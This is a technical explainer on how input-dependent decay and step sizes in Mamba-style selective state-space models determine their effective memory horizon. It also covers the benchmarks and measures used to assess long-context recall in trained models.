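# Decay, gating and the effective memory horizon of selective state-space models

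## What is a selective state-space model, and where does decay enter it?

A selective state-space model is a neural network that reads a sequence one token at a time (in text, a token is a word or part of a word) and stores what it has read in a fixed-size set of numbers called the state. At each token, the network decays the old state by multiplying it by factors between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current input, and then adds a contribution from the new token. Gu and Dao (2023) introduced the design in *Mamba* and tested it on language, audio and DNA. Mamba-2 followed in 2024, and several large language models now combine such layers with attention, the mechanism at the core of the Transformer.

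### A state of fixed size

A recurrent network carries a state from one token to the next. This suits long inputs because each step needs only the current state and the current token, so the millionth token takes no more time or memory than the hundredth. Attention stores a pair of vectors for every token and compares each new token with all of them. It can therefore access the whole text, but its memory use grows with the text's length, and its training compute grows with the square of that length.

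Gu and Dao treat the difference between attention and recurrence as one of compression. Attention does not compress its context, which makes it effective but computationally demanding, while a recurrent model is only as good as the information it keeps in its state. In their measurements, Mamba generated text four to five times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, because it has no store that grows with the context, so it could process many more sequences at once. However, its state has a fixed size. In a model of width 2,048, a Mamba layer has 4,096 channels with 16 numbers each, so it must represent everything it has read with 65,536 numbers, however long the text is.

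### The recurrence

Each channel of a Mamba layer receives one number per token and runs its own copy of the same two equations, an update and a readout:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| x_t | the number that enters the channel at token t | the input |
| h_t | the channel's state after token t: N numbers, all zero before the first token | the update |
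| Δ_t | the step size, a positive number | computed from the input, separately for each channel |
| A | the transition parameter: N negative numbers, one for each entry of the state | learned, then the same for every token |
| B_t | N numbers that set how strongly x_t enters each entry of the state | computed from the input, shared by all channels |
| C_t | N numbers that weight the entries of the state in the output | computed from the input, shared by all channels |
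| y_t | the channel's output at token t | the readout |

The exponential acts on each entry separately, so exp(Δ_t A) is a list of N decay factors, and each entry of the old state shrinks by its own factor before the new token comes in. The layer computes Δ, B and C by multiplying its current input by learned weights. These weights are fixed after training, but Δ, B and C still differ from token to token, while A stays the same. Gu and Dao left A fixed because it affects the decay only through the product Δ_t A, which already varies with Δ_t. They guessed that an input-dependent A would perform about as well, and Lahoti, Li and colleagues later tried one in *Mamba-3* (2026) and found similar performance.

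Each decay factor is the exponential of the step size times A, so it lies between 0 and 1 as long as the step size is positive and A is negative. The linear projection that produces the step size can return any number z, so the layer passes z through the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which is always positive. Softplus is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the decay factor of Mamba-2 as exp(−Δ_t exp(a)), where Δ_t is the step size and a is a learned parameter. A is therefore −exp(a), which is negative for any a. If a factor could stay above 1, the old state would grow exponentially with the length of the input.

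Gu and Dao initialise the bias of the step size so that Δ begins between 0.001 and 0.1, and they start the entries of A at −1, −2, −3 and so on, down to −16 for a state of size 16. The slowest entry in a channel with the smallest step then keeps exp(−0.001), or 99.9 percent, of its content at each token, while the fastest entry in a channel with the largest step keeps exp(−1.6), or about 20 percent. Even an untrained layer therefore has both very slow and very fast decay. These factors multiply from token to token, and their product, the retention, is the fraction of an earlier token's contribution that remains.

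### From a fixed decay to one that depends on the input

The equations come from S4, a structured state-space model. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) built S4 from a differential equation used in control theory, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t). In S4, A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token, so a token's influence depends only on how many steps ago it came. The whole layer is therefore equivalent to one long convolution, a weighted sum over past inputs with fixed weights, which a computer can evaluate for all positions at once. S4's memory came from setting A to the HiPPO matrix, which makes the state a running summary of the input's history. In an earlier model, replacing a random matrix with this one had raised accuracy on handwritten digits, read pixel by pixel, from 60 to 98 percent. Later versions simplified A to a diagonal matrix,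 with one number per entry of the state. But with a fixed decay, a filler such as "um" reduces the old state exactly as much as a name does. Gu and Dao made Δ, B and C functions of the input, which they call selection. The layer could then no longer be computed as a convolution, so they used a parallel scan, an algorithm that computes a recurrence in large blocks instead of strictly step by step.

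### The step size as a gate

Δ is called the step size because it is the length of time for which the continuous system receives the current token. If the input stays constant during that time, the differential equation has an exact solution, the zero-order hold. Its decay factor is exp(ΔA), as above, and its coefficient on the new input is (exp(ΔA) − 1)/A times B.

Gu and Dao work out the smallest case: one number of state, A = −1 and B = 1. Let z_t be the output of the linear projection, so that Δ_t = log(1 + e^(z_t)). The decay factor becomes

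exp(−Δ_t) = 1/(1 + e^(z_t)) = 1 − g_t,

where g_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t)) is the logistic sigmoid of z_t, a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient on the new input is 1 − exp(−Δ_t), which is g_t. The update is therefore

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t.

This is the gate of classical recurrent networks such as the LSTM and the GRU. When Δ_t is large, g_t is close to 1 and the new token overwrites the state, but when Δ_t is close to zero, g_t is too, and the token leaves the state almost unchanged.

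The correspondence is not exact in practice. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the released code of Mamba and Mamba-2 uses the simpler coefficient Δ_t B_t for the input term, as in the update at the head of this section, instead of the zero-order hold stated in the Mamba paper. Both rules give the same decay but weight the input differently. For g_t = 0.1 the code's coefficient is 0.105, which is close to g_t, but for g_t = 0.9 it is 2.3. A large step in the actual models still erases most of the old state, but it adds an amplified copy of the new token, whereas the classical gate would take a weighted average of the old state and the new token.

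The step size Δ controls both forgetting and writing. B_t partly separates the two, since a large step with a small B_t erases without writing much, and a small step with a large B_t writes with little erasure. Gu and Dao trained models of about 350 million parameters with different combinations of input-dependent parameters and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, where lower is better). With nothing dependent on the input, perplexity was 10.93. Selective B alone lowered it to 10.15, selective C alone to 9.98, selective Δ alone to 9.81, and all three together to 8.71. Input-dependent decay was thus the most valuable single change, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. Gu and Dao also varied the size of the state. When B and C were fixed, growing the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel barely lowered perplexity (9.88 to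 9.81), but when they depended on the input, the same growth lowered it from 9.73 to 8.71. This suggests that a larger state helps little unless the layer can also control what is written to it and read from it.

### The other gate

A Mamba block contains a second mechanism called a gate, which is unrelated to decay. The block sends its input down two branches. One goes through the recurrence, and the other passes through SiLU, a smooth activation function, then multiplies the recurrence's output elementwise at the same position. This gate can suppress or amplify the layer's output for a token, but it does not change the state or carry information between positions.

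Gu and Dao tested the output gate and selection separately on their Selective Copying task, in which a model must reproduce, in order, 16 data tokens scattered at random among filler in a sequence of 4,096. An S4 layer, whose decay is fixed, scored 18.3 percent without the gate and 56.4 percent inside the gated Mamba block. A selective layer scored 97.0 percent without the gate and 99.8 percent in the full Mamba block. The output gate helps, but it cannot replace a decay that depends on the input. Gu and Dao prefer the word "selection" for what Δ, B and C do, to avoid confusing it with gating.

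### What changed in Mamba-2

In Mamba, the 16 entries of a channel's state share one step size but have 16 values of A, so a single channel can hold both a slow and a fast memory. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduces Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head one value of A and one step size per token. Everything in a head therefore decays at the same rate, and slow and fast memories have to be in different heads. With 64-channel heads, the 4,096-channel layer from the earlier example has 64 decay factors per token instead of 65,536.

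Simplifying to one decay factor per head made the model faster, because it turns most of the computation into multiplications of large matrices, which graphics processors do best. Dao and Gu report that the new method runs two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan and allows a state at least eight times as large with little slowdown. They tested larger states on associative recall, in which the model reads many pairs of keys and values and must then give the value for each key. Recall improved each time they enlarged the state, from 16 to 64 and then to 256 numbers per channel. State size alone does not explain the difference between the two models, however, because Mamba-2 also clearly beat Mamba when both used 16. Dao and Gu could not tell which part of the new design was responsible.

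### The short convolution

Both architectures apply a short causal convolution before the recurrence. It replaces each value in a channel with a learned weighted sum of that value and the ones just before it. The window is usually four tokens, as in the unmodified Mamba-2 block that *Linear-Time Online Visual Geometry Transformer with Hybrid Architecture* (2026) describes. The idea came from H3, an earlier state-space architecture.

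The convolution's role is easiest to see in recall. Suppose "Potter" follows "Harry" in a text and the model should later complete "Harry" with "Potter". The layer has to store "Potter" under an address made from "Harry", but the recurrence writes only what is present at the current token. The convolution combines the two words before the write. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows that a single layer can solve associative recall with arbitrarily high probability without gating, nonlinearities or normalisation. This simplified layer consists of the convolution followed by linear attention (attention rewritten as a simple recurrence).

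The convolution matters in larger models too. When Allen-Zhu (2025) removed it from Mamba-2 in *Physics of Language Models*, performance fell to that of gated linear attention, a simpler recurrent design, both on synthetic tasks and in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary text. So not every advantage of Mamba-2 is evidence for its decay mechanism. The convolution can be replaced, however. Lahoti and colleagues dropped it from Mamba-3 after they changed the update to include the previous token's input and added learned biases to B and C.

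The order of operations also affects the decay. Mamba computes Δ from the output of the convolution, so the decay at each token depends on that token and the three before it. In Mamba-2, x, B and C pass through the convolution but Δ does not, as the block equations in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) show. The decay then depends only on the layer's input at that position, though in deeper layers that input already carries information from earlier tokens.

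### Tests of long memory

A few tests recur in research on how far back these models reach and why many of them fail beyond their training length.

In passkey retrieval, the model must repeat a short code hidden at some depth in a long, irrelevant text. Chen and colleagues use a five-digit code. The needle-in-a-haystack test is similar but hides a sentence. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, made the hidden sentence factually wrong so that a model could not answer from what it had learned in training.

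PG-19 is a collection of full-length Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. Researchers use it to track how perplexity changes as the preceding text gets longer. Low perplexity is weak evidence of long memory, because the last few sentences are usually enough to predict the next word, and Wang and colleagues warn against relying on it as a test of long memory. Perplexity also depends on which tokens are averaged. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) counts only those at the far end of the context, which gives higher perplexity than the usual average over all positions.

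RULER is a set of mostly synthetic tasks whose length the tester can choose. It extends the search for one hidden item to several items, and adds tasks that involve following chains of variable assignments and counting frequent words.

LongBench uses real material, and its tasks are answering questions about documents, summarising reports and news, and completing computer code. A variant, LongBench-E, groups its examples by length (up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and more than 8,000) to show whether scores drop as length increases. These tasks are closer to practical use than retrieving a hidden code, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model can fail to summarise a report even when its state has preserved the content.

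## How do input-dependent decay rates set how far back a token reaches?

A token's reach depends on the step sizes of the tokens that follow it. How much of it remains depends only on A and the sum of those step sizes, so two passages of equal length can leave very different amounts of the same earlier token.

### The weight of one token in a later output

Starting from an empty state, the first three updates of a channel give

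h_1 = Δ_1 B_1 x_1

h_2 = exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + Δ_2 B_2 x_2

h_3 = exp((Δ_2 + Δ_3) A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + exp(Δ_3 A) Δ_2 B_2 x_2 + Δ_3 B_3 x_3

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the step sizes accumulate. After the readout with C_i, the output at token i is a weighted sum of all inputs so far, and the weight of token j in it is

w_(i,j) = C_i exp(A ΣΔ) B_j Δ_j,

where ΣΔ is the accumulated step size, Δ_(j+1) + … + Δ_i. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arranged such weights in a matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input, which has the same form as a table of attention weights. Ben-Kish and colleagues then rewrote the product of decay factors as exp(A ΣΔ) and pointed out that ΣΔ is the only part of it that depends on the length of the input.

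Δ_j B_j sets how strongly token j enters the state, exp(A ΣΔ) is its retention, and C_i sets how the layer reads the state at token i. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) compares B and C to the keys and queries of attention. In Mamba-2, where each head has a single A, token j's weight at token i is the retention times Δ_j times the dot product of C_i and B_j. In Mamba, each of the 16 entries of a channel's state has its own A, so the weight is a sum of 16 such terms.

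Token j's own step size is missing from its ΣΔ. A large Δ_j therefore strengthens token j and weakens every token before it.

Unlike attention weights, these weights do not add up to 1. *Demystify Mamba in Vision* (2024) lists this missing normalisation among the differences between Mamba and linear attention. Retention therefore measures how much of a token's contribution remains, but not how large that remainder is compared with everything else in the state. For example, a remaining tenth may be useful only if the layer has written little to the state since.

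### A budget of accumulated step size

For a single entry of the state, retention is exp(−|A| ΣΔ), where ΣΔ is the step size summed over the tokens that follow. To keep at least a fraction r of a token, ΣΔ must not exceed ln(1/r)/|A|. With A = −1, half of the token is left when ΣΔ reaches 0.69, 37 percent at 1, 10 percent at 2.3 and 1 percent at 4.6. Retention depends on the accumulated step size and not directly on the number of tokens, so the same memory horizon can span few tokens in one text and many in another.

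Suppose that A = −1 and every token has a step size of 0.001. ΣΔ is 2 after 2,000 tokens and 16 after 16,000, so retention falls from 0.135 to about 0.0000001. Making the text eight times as long raises retention to the eighth power, so a channel that works well at 2,000 tokens can retain almost nothing from the first token at 16,000.

Now suppose that 1,000 tokens have a step size of 0.0005 and ten others have a step size of 0.2. The thousand add 0.5 to the sum and the ten add 2, for a total of 2.5 and a retention of 0.08. The ten tokens make up about 1 percent of the passage but contribute four fifths of the sum. Without them, 61 percent of the earlier token's contribution would have remained. The order of the steps doesn't affect retention of a token that precedes the whole passage, but it greatly affects retention of tokens inside it. If the ten large steps come in a row, a token just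 before them loses 86 percent of its contribution within ten tokens, while a token just after them loses nothing to those steps. Retention can therefore drop sharply over a few tokens, and the distance between two tokens predicts it poorly unless the step sizes are fairly even.

In principle, the budget can last for a very long text. For very negative z, the softplus that produces Δ is close to e^z, so lowering z by 2.3 divides the step size by ten. With A = −1, keeping 37 percent of a token over 2,000 tokens requires an average step of 0.0005, or a z of about −7.6. Over a million tokens, it requires a z of about −13.8. Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on an induction task, in which the model must repeat what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The model trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still answered perfectly on sequences of 1,048,576. If one entry with A = −1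 still held half of the answer at the end, the average step on the tokens in between was below 0.0000007. However, this task has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and one pattern to look for, so the tokens to ignore are easy to identify. In ordinary text, many more tokens carry something worth storing.

If the average step stays the same, ΣΔ grows in proportion to the length of the text. The HiPPO theory behind S4 avoided this. Wang and colleagues point out that its original equations divide A by the elapsed time t, which gives the whole history equal importance. They add that S4 and Mamba dropped the division, after which recent inputs counted exponentially more. With A = −1 and a step of 1/t at token t, the sum from token j to token i would be about ln(i/j) and retention would be j/i, so a token at position 1,000 would have a tenth of its contribution left at position 10,000. Mamba computes Δ from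 the content of the input and has no explicit position to divide by.

### Time constants before training

With a constant step size, retention falls to 1/e, or 37 percent, after 1/(|A|Δ) tokens. This number is the time constant, which Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DAMI*, call the e-folding time. The starting values in the Mamba paper, −1 to −16 for A and 0.001 to 0.1 for Δ, give time constants from 1,000 tokens down to less than one:

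| | Δ = 0.001 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = −1 | 1,000 tokens | 100 | 10 |
| A = −4 | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |
| A = −16 | 63 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

The number of channels that start out slow depends on how the step sizes are distributed between the two limits. Gu and Dao's paper draws them uniformly. The library lrnnx, which contains a modified copy of their code, draws them log-uniformly, so that values between 0.001 and 0.01 are as likely as values between 0.01 and 0.1. Under the paper's rule, the slowest entry of a typical channel has a time constant of 20 tokens, and only 9 percent of channels have one above 100. Under the library's rule, half of the channels have one above 100. A Mamba-2 implementation on Hugging Face has the same limits for Δ and magnitudes of A from 1 to 16, which gives the same range of time constants, though each head has only one time constant.

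The log-uniform draw predates Mamba. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021) set the limits about a factor of 100 apart to cover the dataset's sequence lengths, and gave copies of a layer different step sizes so they would work on several timescales. *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) describes the usual rule as scaling Δ with 1/L for sequences of length L, and argues that the right choice also depends on how strongly the inputs are correlated with one another. By the 1/L rule, Mamba's defaults suit sequences of 10 to 1,000 tokens, but Gu and Dao trained their language models on sequences of 2,048. Over that length, even the slowest entry decays to 13 percent at its initial step size.

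These figures describe the bias of the step size Δ. The projection of the input raises or lowers Δ around it at every token, and training can change all of these parameters. Feng and colleagues measured how far the starting values persist in Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent model whose decay factor has the same formula as Mamba-2's. In models of about 100 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, the correlation between initial and final values was 0.93 for the logarithm of |A| and 0.94 for the bias of Δ. So heads that start out slow tend to stay slow relative to the others. But a shift shared by all heads does not affect the correlation. If training had halved every |A|, and so doubled every time constant, the correlation for the logarithm of |A| would be exactly 1. The result supports careful initialisation, but it does not mean that trained models keep their initial horizons.

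### Protecting old content means taking in less

The step size Δ controls both writing and forgetting, so each step that writes a later token into the state also adds to ΣΔ and helps erase the earlier token. An LSTM, by contrast, computes its input and forget gates separately.

In the one-number case from the previous section, each update is a weighted average, so the fraction of the old state that survives and the weights of all later tokens add up to 1. If 90 percent of the old state survives the next 1,000 tokens, the weights of those tokens total 10 percent, or 0.01 percent each on average. The layer can give one of them more weight only by giving the others less or by keeping less of the old state.

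In the full layer, B_t also affects how strongly a token is written, but a step of 0.001 needs a B_t 100 times as large as a step of 0.1 to write equally strongly. Different heads can also retain different content, some keeping old content and others recent text. How much a given step size erases depends on A. Ten tokens with a step size of 0.2 erase 86 percent of an entry with A = −1, but only 2 percent of an entry with A = −0.01. A head with A near zero can therefore write at normal strength and erase almost nothing, but it also retains irrelevant tokens.

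Writing a token more strongly to the state also extends its reach. A write ten times as strong offsets a retention of one tenth, which allows an extra 2.3 of ΣΔ when A = −1, or 2,300 more tokens at a step size of 0.001. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested how much such differences matter in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt named a person and then listed a phone book, with 150 entries for one model and 400 for the other. The model had to return that person's ten-digit number. Because the name came first, the model could in principle ignore every other entry, so its limited state size should not have been an obstacle. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists.

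Yarden and colleagues then ran the prompt without the added word but replaced the step sizes of the ten digits with those recorded when the word was present. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked version, and the reverse exchange lowered it to that of the unmarked one. Enlarging the same ten step sizes by a constant factor brought accuracy close to 100 percent, and shrinking them caused a severe drop. They did not directly change the step sizes of the entries that followed, so a stronger write was enough to make the number recoverable despite decay over the rest of the phone book. The models failed this test mainly because they wrote the right entry too weakly relative to the others. Decay could still be the limit on much longer inputs, where an exponential loss outgrows any fixed increase in write strength.

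### How different rates add up

A layer has many channels or heads, and its output projection adds their results. The sum of several exponentials can decline much more slowly than any single exponential over distances within the range of their time constants. The table compares the retention of one head with the average retention of three, at constant step sizes.

| Distance in tokens | One head, time constant 100 | Average of three heads, time constants 10, 100 and 1,000 |
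|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | less than 10^−43 | 0.00002 |

Between 10 and 1,000 tokens, the average of three heads falls to about a sixth of its value, while the single head falls to nearly zero. Beyond 1,000 tokens, only the slowest-decaying head still contributes, so the decline becomes exponential again.

Feng and colleagues use this property to argue for time constants in a geometric series. A power law s^(−β), where s is the distance, is an integral over exponentials with all possible decay rates, and a finite number of heads can approximate it over a limited range. They cite measurements showing that the statistical dependence between characters in English and French falls off roughly as a power law. A layer with many timescales would match such text better than a layer with only one. The calculation treats each head's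 decay as constant and ignores interference from later tokens, so it describes what a layer could do if its step sizes were even.

Wang and colleagues found that the largest and smallest decay factors differ by less than 0.5 in over 60 percent of the channels they examined, and concluded that most channels cannot combine strong retention with strong forgetting. But decay factors that differ only slightly can have very different time constants. At the initial values and a step size of 0.001, the 16 factors of a channel lie between 0.984 and 0.999, yet their time constants run from 63 to 1,000 tokens. Such a channel still has no entry that forgets within a few tokens.

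They also read the unrolled recurrence as showing that nearer tokens always get more "attention" than distant ones, but this is true only of the retention in each entry. The full weight also includes Δ_j, B_j and C_i, so a distant token with a large step can outweigh a near one with a small step. A distant token can also get more weight when the steps are equal, if a slow and a fast entry contribute to the output with opposite signs. If the two entries have time constants of 1,000 and 10 tokens, the difference between their retentions is zero at distance zero, peaks at about 47 tokens and then declines. A layer can thus give the most weight to tokens at some distance, though its slowest entry limits how far back that distance can be.

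### Relaying information through the layers

Each layer's output at a given position contains information from earlier tokens, which the next layer can carry further. In an idealised stack, suppose every layer gives a weight of 0.01 × 0.99^s to the input s tokens back. Information then travels an average of 99 tokens per layer, or 990 tokens over ten layers. The share of the total weight that falls on inputs more than 1,000 tokens back rises from 0.004 percent in a single layer to a little under half after ten. The gain is smaller in a real model because each block also passes its input on unchanged through a residual connection, which adds no distance. Far beyond the average, the stack's weights still decline almost exponentially, so the horizon is longer but still finite.

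Wang and colleagues looked for this effect by training Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers and 140 to 550 million parameters. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, depth made little difference up to 48 layers. On sequences of 8,192, deeper models had lower loss than shallower ones of the same size, though the gain levelled off between 32 and 48 layers and reversed at 64 and 72. Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes the representations of different tokens increasingly alike. The benefit at 8,192 tokens is consistent with relaying, but it could also come from the deeper models' larger total state. At a fixed number of parameters, a 48-layer model has roughly 1.7 times the total state of a 16-layer one, because each layer's state grows with width while its parameters grow with the square of width.

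Relaying information through several layers also means that the earlier layers lack it. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a token's representation whether it belonged to the requested phone-book entry. When the word "target" stood next to the entry, the classifiers could do this after one or two layers. Without it, they took nearly ten layers to reach full accuracy, and the step sizes began to reflect the entry's relevance several layers after that. Yet most of the improvement from correcting the step sizes came from the early and middle layers. Some of the layers that had to store the number were therefore computing their step sizes before the relevant information had reached them. A layer computes Δ from the current token's representation, so it cannot use a request held in its own state to set how strongly it writes.

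### The recency theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that influence in a single layer falls at least exponentially with distance. They measure influence by the derivative |∂y_t/∂x_s|, which is how much a small change in the input at token s changes the output at a later token t. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded (formally, that they come from a compact set), that each token's parameters depend only on the input at that token and do so smoothly, and that the transition is diagonal with every decay factor strictly between 0 and 1. If A_max is the largest decay factor at any position and in any entry of the state, then

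|∂y_t/∂x_s| ≤ K exp(−κ(t − s)), with κ = ln(1/A_max),

where K does not depend on s or t. The theorem covers selective layers as well as those with fixed decay, and Wang and colleagues extend it to complex-valued states.

The proof unrolls the recurrence and separates two ways token s can affect a later output. The token writes its own content into the state, and its step size changes how much of all older content survives. Later decay factors, each at most A_max, shrink both effects. Summing the second effect over all older tokens gives a geometric series, which contributes the term 1/(1/A_max − 1) to the constant K.

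Both parts of the bound weaken as A_max approaches 1. The exponential halves every 693 tokens at A_max = 0.999 and every 693,000 at 0.999999, while the term in K rises from 999 to 999,999. If the state has one entry and all other constants equal 1, the bound is A_max^(t−s)/(1 − A_max). It stays above 1 for the first 6,900 tokens at A_max = 0.999 and for the first 13.8 million at 0.999999. Over those distances, the bound does not rule out an effect as large as that of a token the layer has just written. The theorem guarantees that a layer eventually forgets, but it does not set a horizon that applies to every model.

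A_max is also a poor summary of retention in a particular text, because one near-zero step in one slow entry is enough to bring it close to 1. In the earlier example with 1,000 small steps and ten large ones, A_max is exp(−0.0005), or 0.9995. Over the 1,010 tokens, the exponential part of the bound is 0.60, while the actual retention is 0.08. The bound is correct, but the sum of the step sizes gives the exact retention.

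The million-token induction result is therefore compatible with the theorem, because a model that has learned near-zero steps for irrelevant tokens has an A_max extremely close to 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that selection can raise A_max in this way, but add that starting A at negative integers speeds up the decay. They also conclude that selective models are inherently biased towards recent tokens at the distances that matter for language. This stronger claim needs evidence about the decay factors that training produces. Their measurements provide some, since influence in Mamba language models fell roughly exponentially with distance both before and after training.

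## How is the reach of a trained model measured?

Researchers measure the reach of a trained model either by computing how strongly the positions inside a layer connect to earlier ones, or by changing the input and recording how the prediction changes. The results often differ. A token with a large weight in one layer may have little effect on the prediction, and a distant token with almost no direct weight in any layer can determine the prediction if several layers pass its information along.

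### The hidden attention matrix

Most measures start from a channel's hidden attention matrix, which contains the weights w_(i,j) with outputs as rows and inputs as columns. A channel with a short reach has large values only near the diagonal, while one with a long reach also has large values far to the left of it.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* compares such maps from Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters, with the attention maps of Pythia-160M, a Transformer trained on the same text collection. In both models, connections between distant tokens appear mostly in the deeper layers. The maps cover only the first 64 tokens, so even these distant tokens are fewer than 64 positions apart. The maps also don't show how strong the connections are, because Ali, Zimerman and Wolf rescaled the absolute values in each Mamba map to a common range. They point out that some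 columns look active but have very small weights.

Every channel has its own matrix. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable Transformer has three attention heads, so the Mamba produces over a thousand times as many matrices if each state entry in a channel counts separately. There are too many to inspect individually, so measures of reach either average the weights or sample a few channels. Averaging can hide strong connections because these weights, unlike those of ordinary attention, can be negative. A strong positive weight in one channel and a strong negative weight in another can average to zero even though both affect the output.

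The layer multiplies the weight by the input x_j, so the weight alone also leaves out the input's size. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that Vision Mamba models develop artefact tokens with unusually large norms. Such a token contributes more than a token of ordinary norm with the same weight.

### Mamba Mean Distance

Ben-Kish and colleagues reduce each map to one number, the Mamba Mean Distance. For an input of L tokens it is

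Σ_j (L − j) |w_(L,j)| / Σ_k |w_(L,k)|,

where both sums run over all positions up to L. Taking absolute values and dividing by their total turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. The result is the average distance, in tokens, between the last position and the inputs that contribute to it. Ben-Kish and colleagues adapted the measure from one for vision Transformers. They apply it only to the last token, because the end of a long input is where information from the beginning disappears first.

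They trained language models with 80 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using a different training length for each. They averaged the distance over all channels, all layers and 100 test examples. The distance grew with input length but fell sharply as a share of it.

A fixed memory horizon would produce the same pattern. If the weights decay exponentially with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, the mean distance is about 690 tokens for an input of 2,000 and about 1,000 for an input of 16,000. As a share of input length, the mean distance falls from 34 to 6 percent, whereas weights spread evenly over the whole input would give 50 percent at any length. The experiment therefore suggests that the models' reach does not grow in proportion to the input, but it does not show that they use fewer tokens of a long text than of a short one.

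The measure also works for single layers. In Mamba-130M, layers 16 and 17 have the longest reach. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained this model on passkey retrieval with sequences of 2,000 tokens and drew the map of layer 17. The map was dense with weights at 2,000 tokens but sparse at 16,000, where the weights of the first tokens vanished well before the last rows, which they attribute to the growth of ΣΔ. They also use the measure to choose the layers in which their method skips tokens.

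Very different patterns of weight can have the same mean distance. If half of the weight is on the current token and half on a token 2,000 positions back, the mean distance is 1,000, the same as for weight spread evenly over the last 2,000 tokens. Dividing by the total weight also removes the strength of the output, so a channel that contributes almost nothing can have the same mean distance as one that dominates the layer. When the average covers thousands of channels, a few with a very long reach barely change it, even if the model's recall depends on them.

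### Local and global channels

In *LongMamba*, Ye, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured the reach of individual channels. They ran a text from Mamba's training data through Mamba-130M and drew the maps of five of the 1,536 channels in the 12th layer. They defined a channel's receptive field as the region of its map where the weights exceed 0.001. Three of these, the "local" channels, had short receptive fields, while the two "global" channels reached back over nearly the whole training length of 2,000 tokens. When the text was 16,000 tokens long, the global channels' receptive fields no longer covered it. Further maps in the paper's appendix show the same division between local and global channels.

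An average over channels can therefore mislead, because it may describe a medium reach that no channel has. The cut-off also has a weakness, because it is an absolute number. With a time constant of 100 tokens, a weight that starts at 1 falls below 0.001 after 691 tokens, but one that starts at 0.1 does so after 461. Two channels with identical decay can thus have different receptive fields because one writes or reads more strongly. Weights that are negligible individually can also matter together. For example, ten thousand tokens with a weight of 0.0005 each have a combined weight of 5.

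Ye and colleagues instead use retention to sort all of a model's channels automatically. For each channel, they measure retention over the training length, average it across the entries of the channel's state, and count the channel as global if the average exceeds a threshold. Retention does not depend on scale, but it ignores whether the channel writes or reads anything useful.

### Influence scores

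Hidden attention weights treat Δ, B and C as fixed, so they leave out a token's effect on the retention of older content. The influence score |∂y_t/∂x_s|, which Wang and colleagues bound in their recency theorem, includes this effect. They plotted the logarithm of the score against distance for Mamba models of several sizes and found a roughly straight line, which indicates exponential decay, both at initialisation and throughout training. The slope of the line gives the time constant.

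Wang and colleagues conclude that recency is built into the architecture and does not come only from the statistics of text, because the line is already present before training. That conclusion is reasonable for the shape of the curve, but the memory horizon depends on the slope, which training can change while the line stays straight.

It also matters whether the scores are averaged before or after taking the logarithm. If each channel's score decays exponentially with distance, the average of the logarithms is a straight line, however much the decay rates differ. The logarithm of the average score instead flattens at long distances, where only the slowest-decaying channels still contribute. A straight line obtained by averaging logarithms therefore does not rule out a few channels that retain information much longer than the rest.

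A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, so it can miss the effect of replacing one token with another. Softplus is nearly flat for very negative inputs, so when a token's step size is close to zero, the derivative through that step size is also close to zero. Yet a different token in the same position might have had a large step size and erased most of the state.

The same kind of measure can show limits unrelated to decay. *SF-Mamba* (2026) uses squared gradients to draw the receptive fields of image models. MambaVision, which scans an image in a single direction, cannot use anything below the current position except through its convolutions.

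In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) compute a different influence score by adding up a token's effects on its own output and all later ones. In three Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the later, generated tokens scored 0.75 to 0.97 times as high as the earlier prompt tokens, yet the abstract describes a strong recency bias. Neither description establishes how well the model remembers, because the sum favours early tokens, which have more outputs after them. A token that strongly affected its next hundred outputs and then vanished from the state can have a higher score than one that still affects the final prediction.

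### Why a weight in one layer is not the same as use by the model

Because layers relay information, a connection that spans ten tokens in layer 17 may carry information from a thousand tokens back. A strong connection may still have no effect, because the output gate can suppress the result of the scan, the output projection can cancel one channel against another, and later layers may not respond to what remains.

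Attention rollout is a simple way to combine layers. For each layer, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf average the hidden attention matrices over all channels and add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. They then multiply the results across layers. This accounts for relaying but omits the output gate, and weights with opposite signs cancel in the average.

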